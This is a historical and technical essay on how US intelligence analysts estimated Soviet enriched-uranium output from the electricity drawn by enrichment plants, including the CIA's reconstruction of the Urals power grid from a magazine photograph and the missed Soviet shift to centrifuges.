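# Estimating Soviet uranium enrichment from electricity use: the missed change to centrifuges and its bearing on estimates of Chinese computing power

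## How is uranium enriched, and why does the electricity used reveal the output?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, either for reactor fuel or for nuclear weapons. For decades the process took so much electricity that an outsider who knew a plant's power draw could work out roughly how much enriched uranium it made. From the 1950s, US intelligence analysts estimated Soviet output this way, assuming that the plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes a great deal of electricity. According to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), the Soviet Union began to introduce gas centrifuges in 1964. Centrifuges do the same work with a small fraction of the electricity, but in an estimate that same year US analysts judged significant centrifuge production unlikely. A similar problem arises today in estimating China's computing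 power for artificial intelligence from the electricity its data centers draw, because the efficiency of the chips is uncertain.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the one isotope in it that can sustain a chain reaction. The common types of power reactor need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has at least 20 percent, and weapon-grade material about 90 percent. According to *Uranium Enrichment* (Makhijani, Chalmers and Smith, 2004), the Hiroshima bomb contained about 60 kg of HEU, and a typical modern uranium weapon contains 20 to 25 kg.

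### Two ways to separate the isotopes

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants mostly exploit the difference in mass, which is a little over 1 percent. Both of the main methods use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at about 56°C. Natural fluorine has only one isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

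Gaseous diffusion works because all molecules in a gas at a given temperature have the same average energy of motion, so lighter ones move faster. For uranium hexafluoride the difference in speed is 0.43 percent, as Krass (1983) calculates in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. A diffusion stage presses the gas against a thin barrier full of microscopic pores, and a slightly larger share of the light molecules gets through. The gas loses pressure as it crosses the barrier, so a compressor has to restore the pressure before the next stage. Compression heats the gas, and a cooler then removes the heat, which carries away most of the energy the compressors put in. Because each stage enriches the gas only slightly, Krass puts the number of stages between natural uranium and weapon-grade material at more than 3,500. The original cascade (the chain of connected stages) at the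 US plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, had 4,020, according to the Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment*.

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a vacuum casing, at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*. The spin drives the heavier molecules slightly more strongly toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Real designs are secret, so Krass uses a hypothetical rotor with a radius of 10 cm and a speed of 800 revolutions a second. The acceleration at its wall is more than 250,000 times that of gravity, and the ratio of light to heavy isotope differs by about 15 percent between axis and wall. A slow vertical circulation of the gas raises the separation to about 50 percent over a rotor 1.5 m long. Unlike diffusion, this process doesn't force the gas through a barrier, so there is no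 large pressure loss to reverse at every stage. Once the rotor is up to speed, the motor only has to overcome drag, which the vacuum and a magnetic bearing keep low. Krass calculates that producing 3 percent reactor fuel takes 11 to 13 centrifuge stages, compared with about 1,290 diffusion stages.

### Separative work

Kilograms alone are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant does, because a kilogram at 90 percent takes far more effort than a kilogram at 3 percent. The scientists who worked out the theory in the early 1940s wanted a quantity that would credit a stage with the same amount of work wherever it stood in the cascade, and that would rise and fall roughly with the energy the stage consumed. They began by giving every mixture a value. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

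V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and climbs as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here F, P and W are the masses of the feed, the enriched product and the leftover depleted uranium, called the tails. The tails assay is the fraction of the tails that is uranium-235. V has no units, so separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of it is one separative work unit (SWU). An SWU is not an amount of energy, although Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) call it a "standard of energy" in *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the US Congress. The error matters because plants differ in how much electricity they use per SWU.

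Two further equations fix the masses, because no uranium disappears inside the plant and no uranium-235 does either:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Take 1 kg of product at 90 percent, natural feed at 0.71 percent and tails at 0.3 percent. The two balances give

F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) = 218.8 kg

and therefore 217.8 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.870 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.8 for the product, 1,256.9 for the tails and 1,065.5 for the feed. The first two less the third leave about 193 SWU, the figure that Makhijani and colleagues also report.

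The amounts of feed and separative work needed depend on the tails assay, which the operator chooses. A plant that strips the tails down to 0.2 percent needs only about 176 kg of natural uranium for the same kilogram of product, but 228 SWU. Operators with cheap uranium and expensive electricity therefore tend to leave more uranium-235 in the tails. In Krass's example, a plant of fixed capacity makes a third more weapon-grade uranium at 0.4 percent tails than at 0.2 percent, but uses more than twice the feed. Outside observers can't see which assay the operator chose. Even for his retrospective estimate of Soviet production, Podvig had to assume assays of 0.3 percent for diffusion and 0.25 percent for centrifuges. He estimates that an average anywhere in that range would put his HEU total off by about 5 percent.

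The link to electricity comes from what happens inside a single stage. Let g be the separation gain, the fraction by which the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream exceeds the ratio in the depleted stream. For a stage that splits its feed into equal halves, and with g small, Krass's formula reduces to

separative work = F·g² / 8

where F is now the uranium passing through that stage. The enrichment level x has dropped out. A kilogram of gas passing through a stage near the bottom of the cascade contributes as much separative work as a kilogram near the top, and it costs about the same to compress. Electricity per SWU is thus roughly constant across a well-designed diffusion plant, whatever product the plant makes, and total electricity becomes a gauge of total separative work.

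The same formula explains why diffusion uses so much electricity. Krass estimates g for diffusion at 0.0042, so the compressors must move about 450,000 kg of uranium for each SWU, counting the same atoms each time they pass through. His hypothetical centrifuge processes 600 kg a year to produce 15.2 SWU, or about 40 kg per SWU. Both estimates come from physical reasoning, not plant records, but a gap that large does not depend on the details.

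### Electricity per SWU

An analyst can estimate a plant's output from its electricity use by using its specific energy consumption, the kilowatt-hours it uses per SWU. Published values for diffusion are fairly close: 2,400 to 2,500 kWh in Makhijani and colleagues, 2,300 to 3,000 in Krass, and 2,500 in La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, a French account. These are general values for the method, not meter readings from a particular plant and period.

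Operating data give only a rough check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, reported that the diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, ran at between 900 and 1,750 megawatts during 2011 and 2012 and produced over 10 million SWU. If the output was 10 million, the plant used between about 1,600 and 3,100 kWh per SWU, a range that includes 2,400 but is too wide to confirm it. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, it would have drawn about 3,100 megawatts, which agrees with La Radioactivité's statement that it needed three to four reactors at full output.

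A third comparison uses figures from Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, who give a draw of roughly 6,000 megawatts for the three US plants together and a capacity of 27.3 million SWU a year. Dividing a year's electricity at that draw by the capacity gives about 1,900 kWh per SWU, lower than any of the published values. The likely reason is that the plants were running below capacity, since the same study describes a glut of enrichment capacity. If so, the calculation divides the electricity used at partial operation by the output possible at full operation, an easy mistake to make even with open plants and published figures.

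The figure for diffusion also depends on how efficient the plant is. A US government *Program summary* of 1981 describes a $1.5 billion project to improve the efficiency of the American plants and raise their capacity by 60 percent. Operators had good reason to make such improvements, since Mahrenholz and Quasebarth estimate that electricity accounted for about 85 percent of the cost of diffusion. A value of 2,400 kWh is reasonable for a late American plant, but using it for a foreign plant of the 1950s assumes that the older plant was just as efficient.

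Figures for centrifuges vary more, and they have fallen over time. Krass reports quoted values of 100 to 300 kWh per SWU for machines of around 1980 and assumes 200 in his example. Makhijani and colleagues give 50 to 60 for later plants, and La Radioactivité gives 50. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth say centrifuges use 5 percent of the electricity of diffusion, which would be about 120 kWh. USEC, the company that ran Paducah, also told investors that switching to centrifuges would cut its electricity needs by 95 percent, but that was a forecast for a plant still under construction. A fair working range for modern machines is 50 to 100 kWh. None of these values was measured on the first Soviet centrifuges, which were older than all these machines and may well have used more.

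### From power to kilograms

Everything now fits into one line:

output in kg = power in kW × hours / (kWh per SWU) / (SWU per kg)

Consider an invented plant that draws 100 megawatts around the clock, puts all of it into enrichment, and makes 90 percent uranium at 0.3 percent tails. In a year it uses 876 million kWh. What it produces depends on what is inside the building:

| Method | kWh per SWU | SWU per year | Weapon-grade uranium per year |
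|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 | 365,000 | 1,890 kg |
| Early centrifuges, high end | 300 | 2.9 million | 15,100 kg |
| Early centrifuges, low end | 100 | 8.8 million | 45,400 kg |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 | 17.5 million | 90,800 kg |

At 20 to 25 kg per weapon, the output in the first row is enough for 75 to 95 weapons a year and the output in the last row is enough for 3,600 or more, although the power supply is 100 megawatts in every row.

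Mistaking centrifuges for diffusion causes the largest error in the calculation. With the values in this table, the analyst would underestimate the plant's output by a factor of 8 to 48. The published values for diffusion range from 2,300 to 3,000 kWh, a difference of only about 30 percent. If the analyst assumes a tails assay of 0.3 percent when it is actually 0.2, the true output is about 15 percent lower than calculated.

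Even a partial change to centrifuges can cause this mistake. If the 100-megawatt plant keeps 90 megawatts for diffusion and gives 10 to centrifuges that use 200 kWh per SWU, the diffusion stages still produce 328,500 SWU and the centrifuges add 438,000. The total is more than double an estimate that assumes only diffusion. A mixture is the realistic case for the Soviet Union, which used both methods side by side for more than two decades.

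Modern centrifuges could match the output of the 100-megawatt diffusion plant on about 2 megawatts, a load that would hardly stand out in an industrial town. Makhijani and colleagues note that a diffusion plant gives off enough heat to be detected remotely, but they think this is useful mainly for following operations at a plant whose location is already known, because many other industries also give off a lot of heat. Nearly all the electricity an enrichment plant uses becomes heat, so a thermal image can at best show how much power the plant is using. An analyst needs other evidence to find out which machines are using it.

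## How did US analysts measure the electricity and turn it into an estimate of enriched uranium?

In the early 1950s US analysts knew neither how much electricity the Soviet enrichment plants used nor how well the machines inside them worked. In February 1954 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment, on the Soviet atomic program. Its summary, CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), lists isotope separation capacity among the most serious gaps in their information. The agencies thought production of uranium-235 had lagged behind that of plutonium, the other material for nuclear weapons, but they could not tell whether the Soviet Union had planned this or had run into technical trouble.

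For plutonium, the analysts could give a range. They estimated the total power of Soviet reactors at 900 to 1,200 megawatts for 1952 and 1953 and expected 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts in 1957. For uranium-235, they considered several courses the Soviet Union might have taken, all consistent with the little evidence they had, and used an average to calculate the weapons stockpile. The resulting tables look much more certain than the evidence behind them. In one example, the Soviet Union has 12 uranium bombs of one megaton each at the end of 1953 and 80 by the middle of 1957.

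Measuring the electricity supply was a way to replace that average with evidence about particular plants.

### Two ways to find a hidden load

The fullest account of the work comes from Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA nuclear specialist who took part in it and described it in secret articles for the agency's in-house journal. In one of them, *The Decryption of a Picture*, he assumes that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes, which is true only as long as the machines stay the same.

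The CIA's economic analysts estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted their estimate of what its towns and ordinary factories consumed, and attributed the remainder to the atomic sites. They worked in kilowatt-hours because most industrial customers use more power at some times than at others, so only a total over a period describes their use properly.

When analysts subtract other users' demand from the total supply, any error in those two large numbers carries over into the much smaller remainder attributed to the atomic sites. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), the Urals had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity. Suppose that all of it was running and that the atomic sites took 1,250 megawatts, leaving 5,250 for everyone else. An analyst who overestimated that other demand by 10 percent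 would find only 725 megawatts for the atomic sites, 42 percent too little. The remainder also doesn't show how much each of the three atomic sites in the Urals used.

Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of power around Boston for the Boston Edison Company, took the other approach for the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division. He collected data on the generating stations and transmission lines near each atomic site and worked in megawatts, which measure the rate at which energy flows. Megawatts suit a diffusion plant because it runs day and night at a nearly steady load. Transmission lines don't store power, so whatever enters a junction must also leave it. An analyst who knows what a station generates and where each of its lines goes can therefore work out how much power reaches the plant.

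Reeves's method also involves subtraction, but the analyst subtracts only the electricity used by customers along a few power lines, instead of that used by customers across a whole industrial region. If a station serves almost nobody except the atomic plant, there is very little to subtract. However, the method requires a map of the network. CIA managers had considerable doubt that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable results.

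### The dispatching board

Novouralsk, the main target, lay north of Sverdlovsk (today's Yekaterinburg). Kyshtym, the largest Soviet plutonium site, lay to the south, between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk. A closed complex whose purpose the analysts did not know lay north of Novouralsk, near Nizhnyaya Tura.

The Soviet authorities treated electricity in the Urals as a secret. Censors reviewed every published article, and foreigners could visit little more than three cities in the area. Reeves had only two serious surveys of the whole network, both intelligence reports that the German general staff had received in 1944.

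In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the central dispatching office in Sverdlovsk, from the July issue of the Soviet picture magazine *Ogonek*. Engineers there controlled the Urals grid by push button and telephone. A wall-sized board appeared to show the major power stations, the lines between them and the substations that supplied customers. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped out part of the board. Reeves had never seen a Soviet dispatching office, and he knew of nobody in the United States or Britain who could read the symbols.

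Lowenhaupt and Reeves argued about the picture for days and gradually arrived at a list of questions that evidence could settle. Did the board cover only the Sverdlovsk area or the whole Urals? Did it include minor lines, or only those at 110 and 220 kilovolts, the voltages used to carry power over long distances? Was north on the left, or had the designers ignored geography?

The board consisted of many rectangular panels. Those crowded with different symbols probably represented generating stations, and the simpler ones substations. The most important question was whether the dots on the substation panels stood for transformers, which change the voltage before power goes to a customer, or for switches. If they were transformers, Reeves could count them to find the power passing through each substation within narrow limits. Counting switches would not help, and Reeves would have to calculate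 the flow from the lines and the output of the stations.

On the station panels, the dots on the side away from the transmission lines might be turbogenerators. If so, Reeves could identify a station by counting them. A British delegation that visited the Urals in 1957 had reported five turbogenerators at the Mid-Urals station, north of Sverdlovsk, and eight at the South Urals station, outside Chelyabinsk. His other information was fragmentary. For example, a press report mentioned the eleventh and twelfth boilers at Nizhnyaya Tura, but he could not relate boilers to generators.

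Reeves's breakthrough came when he recognized a long panel in the lower left corner as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, which had 24 small generators. A meter in front of the panel kept him from counting the generators, but the pattern of transmission lines leaving the station matched a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.

Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. Another line reached the substation from the South Urals station by way of Chelyabinsk and Kamensk. By following these lines in the photograph, he identified the large vertical panel in the middle as South Substation and the panel at the far right as the South Urals station. The South Urals panel had eight dots, which was consistent with the British visit and with a diagram on the back cover of a Soviet engineering magazine. A panel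 in the right place for the Mid-Urals station had five dots.

These matches showed that the board covered the whole Urals and mainly included lines at 110 and 220 kilovolts. East was toward the top and south was to the right. The identifications did not depend on any one match, because a wrong guess about one station would have put its neighbors in the wrong places too.

### The missing line

Reeves took another three months to be sure of the details and two more to work out what they implied. He later counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thinks the count may be too low.

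Some of the most useful evidence was public. In 1948 a Soviet journal briefly reported on a Moscow conference that had laid out a plan for expanding power in the Urals. Reeves treated the plan as a blueprint for supplying the atomic sites, and it proved a reliable guide. A Soviet book on 40 years of electric power in the region, published in late 1958, included a diagram of the network in 1945. Reeves also found another copy of the *Ogonek* picture that showed slightly more at the top. From the extra part he inferred that Novouralsk had a 220-kilovolt substation.

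Analysts could place the atomic sites on the board fairly easily, because each had large substations but no nearby city that needed them. The panel for the Nizhnyaya Tura power station had nine dots, and the anniversary book mentioned turbogenerator number 9, which confirmed the identification. But the picture did not show the connection between that station and Novouralsk. The Soviet technical press had described two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, over 100 miles to the south, whereas the board showed only one line arriving at South Substation from the north.

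One possible explanation was that "South Substation" was a cover name for the substation at Novouralsk. Reeves tested this with photographs from camera balloons that the United States had released to drift across the Soviet Union. One picture showed the cleared strip for the lines from Kama west of Sverdlovsk, much farther south than he had expected. South Substation therefore had to be well south of the city and could not be the one at Novouralsk. He judged from the width of a strip through the trees in another picture that it probably carried two 110-kilovolt lines.

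Reeves solved the rest of the problem with the anniversary book, which gave the length of the first line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles and the date it went into service as August 1951. He measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Novouralsk. He then checked other distances against press reports of how many miles of line the Soviet Union had built in each quarter or year, and they matched. Two lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Novouralsk, and only one continued to South Substation.

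Photographs from a balloon recovered from the water in Iceland showed that the 220-kilovolt route passed by Nizhniy Tagil, the industrial city on the way, without serving it. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura station existed to supply the atomic sites at Nizhnyaya Tura and Novouralsk. This was close to ideal for Reeves's method, because there was little electricity use by ordinary customers to subtract.

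Once Reeves had worked out the northern part of the grid, he could trace the supply to Novouralsk over seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines. In April 1959 he estimated that the enrichment plant there received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the US enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consumed. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the reactor site at Kyshtym and up to 100 megawatts for the unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura.

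These estimates covered the power supply at a single point in time. To find how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated, the analysts also needed to know how that supply had grown since the first plant started. Reeves and the economic analysts spent another year reconstructing the power supply for 1947 through 1957, report by report.

### Checks from the air

In July 1959 a U-2, a high-altitude American reconnaissance plane, photographed Novouralsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. The substations at both sites were much as Reeves had deduced. The dots nearest the transmission lines on the board did stand for switches, so he had been right to calculate from lines and generating stations. From the photographs, analysts concluded that his figure for Novouralsk was about 10 percent too high, which would make the true load about 910 megawatts.

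This is good evidence that the method worked, though it is weaker than a comparison with a meter, because photo interpreters also had to infer the load from equipment they could see outside the buildings. Reeves had used the number of generators at one of the stations to date the *Ogonek* photograph to between mid-1957 and July 1958, at least a year before the U-2 flight. Lowenhaupt doesn't say whether the comparison allowed for growth between those dates. If the plant had expanded, Reeves's figure exceeded the load at the date of the photograph by more than the comparison shows. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on his estimate there.

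The analysts also used the photographs to identify the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura as a site for making and storing nuclear weapons. But Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, a later account based on Russian sources, lists it as a producer of HEU until the late 1950s, before it turned to assembling warheads. Some of the electricity that Reeves found there may therefore have gone to enrichment. At 100 megawatts or less, the amount is smaller than his margin of error at Novouralsk.

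U-2 flights were also the main source on the plant near Tomsk in Siberia, in the closed city of Seversk. According to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*, the evidence before the first flight consisted of three reports from Germans who had lived in the area and a fur hat that a CIA officer had obtained in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. The hat's surface carried uranium at 50 parts per billion, slightly enriched in uranium-235. The laboratories detected no uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors, which ruled out both fallout and uranium that had passed through a reactor. Lowenhaupt concluded that the site was probably an enrichment plant and aimed the flight at a place where a German tailor had seen 12,000 prisoners go to work.

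On August 21, 1957, the U-2 photographed the Tomsk enrichment plant under a clear sky. Four diffusion buildings were operating and a fifth was under construction, and interpreters estimated the capacity of a nearby power station at 400 megawatts. Lowenhaupt puts the enrichment plant at about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 megawatts. If power rose in proportion to size, the Tomsk plant needed about 330 megawatts.

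The analysts could not tell from the pictures how long each building had been running. At the efficiency of late American plants and with 0.3 percent tails, 330 megawatts is enough to make about 6,200 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year, so an error of one year in the starting date would matter. In the spring of 1958 the CIA questioned a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site from July 1955 to February 1956, and his answers settled many of the questions about timing.

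By 1961 the United States also had satellite photographs, which interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center compared with the U-2 pictures and published sources to update the map of the Urals grid. They listed the Verkhne-Tagil power station at more than 800 megawatts, with another 200 under construction, and described it as mainly serving the Novouralsk plant. The Mid-Urals station, at 234 megawatts, served both Novouralsk and Sverdlovsk. The Nizhnyaya Tura station had 550 megawatts. The list shows that Novouralsk had access to a larger supply than Reeves's 1,000 megawatts, but the sum of these capacities is not the plant's consumption, because the stations also had other customers.

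The interpreters were also asked to look south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain the region's large generating capacity. This applied the subtraction method to photographs, since the region seemed to have more power than its known customers needed. They found no significant new industry where the ground was visible. In another area, near the town of Arti, two probable 110-kilovolt lines disappeared under cloud at a place where the maps showed nothing that needed so much power. Limited information suggested a chemical plant, but the interpreters could not rule out some undisclosed use.

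Cloud in the satellite pictures covered the whole area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Novouralsk, the stretch of the grid that mattered most. Secrecy still limits what outsiders can check. The CIA has released the National Photographic Interpretation Center's report in two versions with different deletions, and it withheld 14 pages from one of them. The enrichment plant's name, for example, appears in the entry for Verkhne-Tagil in one version but is blanked out in the other.

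### From megawatts to separative work

To estimate enriched uranium production from these loads, the analysts needed to know the Soviet plants' specific energy consumption. This depends on the quality of the barriers and compressors, which can't be determined from aerial photographs.

Small differences in barrier quality matter because the separative work of a stage rises with the square of its separation gain. If a barrier achieves nine-tenths of the gain of an American one, the stage does only 0.81 times as much separative work for the same flow of gas, so the plant needs about 23 percent more electricity per SWU. If its compressors also use 10 percent more electricity to move the same gas, the total increase is about 36 percent. A plant with both faults would use 3,260 kWh per SWU, compared with 2,400 for a late American plant.

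The table applies both figures to Novouralsk, assuming all of the electricity went into producing 90 percent enriched uranium at 0.3 percent tails. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the CIA's own calculation.

| Power | kWh per SWU | Weapon-grade uranium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 850 megawatts (Reeves's lower limit) | 2,400 | 16,100 kg |
| 910 megawatts (after the U-2 flight) | 2,400 | 17,200 kg |
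| 1,000 megawatts (Reeves's central figure) | 2,400 | 18,900 kg |
| 1,150 megawatts (Reeves's upper limit) | 2,400 | 21,700 kg |
| 1,000 megawatts | 3,260 | 13,900 kg |

Using Reeves's lower limit for the power reduces the estimate by 15 percent. Slightly worse barriers and compressors reduce it by 26 percent with the power held at exactly 1,000 megawatts. After the success with the *Ogonek* picture, the efficiency of the machines could easily be a larger source of error than the power.

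The barrier was the part of this equipment that US intelligence knew best, thanks to defectors and purchase orders. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a Soviet scientist code-named Gong, who defected in 1949, had worked in Moscow on porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion. The authorities had offered a prize of 100,000 rubles for solving the membrane problem. Gong's superior had published papers on what he called skeleton catalysts, which he made by the method Gong described for the membranes. Their pores were about the right size for separating uranium isotopes.

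In 1952 and 1953 CIA agents learned that a Soviet office in Berlin was helping to obtain several million square feet a year of very fine nickel wire mesh. At least one shipment went by air to a Moscow warehouse that a defector had linked to the atomic program. Given the mesh's specifications and quantity, its only plausible atomic use was in diffusion barriers. This was strong evidence that the Soviet Union was building diffusion plants on a large scale, but it did not show how well the finished barriers worked.

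German scientists whom the Soviet Union had recruited after the war supplied some of the missing detail. US and British intelligence had tracked them through their letters to prepare for their return. The article's closing page, in Studies in Intelligence's *45th Anniversary Special Edition*, describes what they reported. One group had worked on plant design and on barriers with a mesh backing. Some had helped to set up a barrier factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and knew how much of the mesh the factory lost in cutting and processing. An analyst could use that figure to convert purchases of mesh into an area of finished barrier, which gives a rough idea of the scale of construction without electricity data.

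The Germans' mathematics looked familiar to the analysts, and the formulas turned out to come from wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. Soviet diffusion theory therefore shared some roots with the American plants, which was one reason to expect the Soviet plants to perform similarly.

One better reason for caution was that two factories using the same theory might not make equally good barriers. In 1954 the agencies had also noted that Soviet atomic practice differed in some cases from that of the United States, Britain and Canada. The U-2 photographs of Tomsk supported this. Before the flights, Lowenhaupt had expected that analysts could easily work out an enrichment plant's power use, cooling water and layout from a good photograph. Instead, skilled interpreters and outside consultants needed months to understand what they were seeing, because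 Soviet engineers had designed everything from scratch. Lowenhaupt thinks that without the Germans' information, the analysts could not have understood the later photographs of the enrichment plants at all.

The Germans' knowledge was also incomplete and soon out of date. Bukharin writes that the Soviet authorities tried to keep them away from work directly related to weapons production and made them wait two years before going home. The authorities did not fully succeed in keeping them away, as the Elektrostal factory shows. Even so, a scientist who had worked on barriers in the early 1950s could not report on improvements made after he left.

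Compressors were even harder to assess from outside. Analysts could use a substation to estimate how much power went into a building, but not how much of it the motors and compressors turned into useful movement of gas. Neither *The Decryption of a Picture* nor Bukharin's article gives the figure for electricity per SWU that the analysts used. Lowenhaupt repeatedly compares Soviet plants with Oak Ridge, which suggests that the analysts at least started from American experience. These comparisons do not show whether the analysts adjusted for less efficient Soviet machines, or by how much.

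### The estimates of 1961 and 1965

By the early 1960s the agencies were publishing quantities of uranium-235. *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, an unsigned summary of a US estimate, gives the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade material by mid-1961 and forecasts about 285,000 kg by mid-1966. The summary does not name the estimate, but its dates suggest that it was CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961), which the agency released in 1999.

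Analysts probably used the word "equivalent" because electricity use indicates the amount of separative work but not the enrichment of the product. Expressing all the output as weapon-grade uranium let them give a single total without knowing how much of it was reactor fuel.

The 1961 figure is consistent with the electrical loads the analysts had found. At 193 SWU per kilogram and 2,400 kWh per SWU, producing 76,000 kg takes about 35 billion kWh, which is what a plant drawing 1,000 megawatts uses in four years. Novouralsk alone drew nearly that much power in the late 1950s, and the Tomsk plant added to it. The comparison shows that diffusion plants could have produced the total with the known power supply. It cannot confirm the estimate, because it uses an American efficiency figure and does not account for the years in which the plants were growing.

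The forecast implies another 209,000 kg in five years, or almost 42,000 kg a year. Under the same assumptions, the plants would have to draw an average of about 2,200 megawatts, slightly more than Oak Ridge, or nearly 2,800 megawatts at 3,000 kWh per SWU. Based on figures from the U-2 photographs, Novouralsk and Tomsk together had drawn about 1,240 megawatts in the late 1950s. The agencies therefore seem to have expected Soviet enrichment to expand rapidly. They had some evidence that power would be available, since the photo interpreters reported that the Soviet Union was building or planning another 3,500 to 4,000 megawatts in the Urals. But analysts couldn't tell from a power station under construction who would use its electricity, so much of the forecast for 1966 had to rely on judgment about Soviet plans.

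The summary lists two identified diffusion plants and a probable third near Lake Baikal, with no other large plant believed to be operating. Bukharin (2004) lists four Soviet enrichment complexes, all of which began with diffusion: Novouralsk, Seversk near Tomsk, Angarsk in the Irkutsk region, and Zelenogorsk in Siberia. Angarsk is evidently the probable plant near Lake Baikal. The Soviet Union had founded the closed city of Zelenogorsk in 1956, but the summary covers only operating plants, so leaving out one still under construction would not have been a mistake. Bukharin reports that by 1965 US intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centers for producing weapons material.

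The uranium ore supply was a poor independent check on the enrichment estimate because the Soviet Union had so much ore. The same summary estimates that the country had obtained about 130,000 metric tons of recoverable uranium by the end of 1960. Making 76,000 kg of weapon-grade material at 0.3 percent tails takes only about 16,600 tons of natural uranium. The whole supply would have been enough for nearly 600,000 kg, leaving aside what the plutonium reactors needed. The enrichment estimate could therefore have been wrong by a factor of several without conflicting with the ore supply.

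The agencies returned to the subject that spring in CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2A-65)* (1965). Bukharin reports that they considered their figures for the diffusion plants' power use reasonably accurate, because they had aerial and satellite photographs and had analyzed the grid. But they regarded their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of how much uranium the plants could make, as very uncertain. He thinks they could have improved these estimates only with detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and of how the operators ran the plants, which the photographs could not provide.

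By 1965, eleven years after using an average for lack of evidence, the agencies had largely solved the problem of measuring the electricity. They acknowledged that they were still uncertain how efficient the Soviet diffusion plants were. In 1964 they had judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, so they were still trying to refine an efficiency figure for diffusion plants alone.

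## When and how did the Soviet Union change to centrifuges?

The Soviet Union began running a small pilot plant of gas centrifuges at Novouralsk in 1957, seven years before the US estimate of 1964. Full-scale plants followed in the 1960s, and centrifuges then replaced diffusion equipment building by building until the early 1990s.

### The short rotor

Soviet research on centrifuges began in the mid-1930s with Fritz Lange, a physicist who had escaped from Nazi Germany. According to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), Lange worked first in Kharkov and then in Sverdlovsk. After the war the Soviet authorities brought in many more German physicists. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, a group of German and Soviet scientists under the physicist Max Steenbeck made a more determined attempt to build a working centrifuge. The group also included Gernot Zippe, an Austrian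 engineer.

A longer rotor does more separative work, but a long, thin tube bends as it spins. At certain speeds, called critical speeds, the bending resonates and grows. These speeds depend on the rotor's shape and on the density and stiffness of its material. In the standard theory of a vibrating tube, doubling the rotor's length cuts its lowest critical speed to about a quarter.

A supercritical centrifuge runs faster than its lowest critical speed, so it has to pass through that speed every time it starts up. The rotor resonates there, and the vibration can destroy the centrifuge unless its builders balance the rotor carefully and damp the vibration. A subcritical centrifuge avoids this resonance because its rotor is short enough to keep its working speed below the lowest critical speed.

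Oleynikov describes Steenbeck as a pioneer of supercritical machines. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, dates the breakthrough to early 1952, when Russian experts proposed a short subcritical centrifuge instead. Its rotor stood on a thin needle, with a magnetic bearing at the top, and fixed scoops drew off the gas. The casing also served as a pump that kept the space around the rotor nearly empty. A sleeve with spiral grooves fitted closely around the upper part of the rotor, and the rotor's spinning surface drove stray gas molecules toward the top, where an outside vacuum system removed them. Most of today's centrifuges share these features.

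Participants disagreed about who deserved credit for the design. Bukharin's article on Soviet secrecy quotes Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, accusing Zippe of patenting a Soviet invention in the West. Western engineers call this type of machine the Zippe centrifuge. Steenbeck's work on supercritical machines fits Sinev's claim that the short rotor was a Soviet idea. But Sinev was defending his own side's work, and the two groups had worked on the problem together, so his account is not enough to establish which group contributed what.

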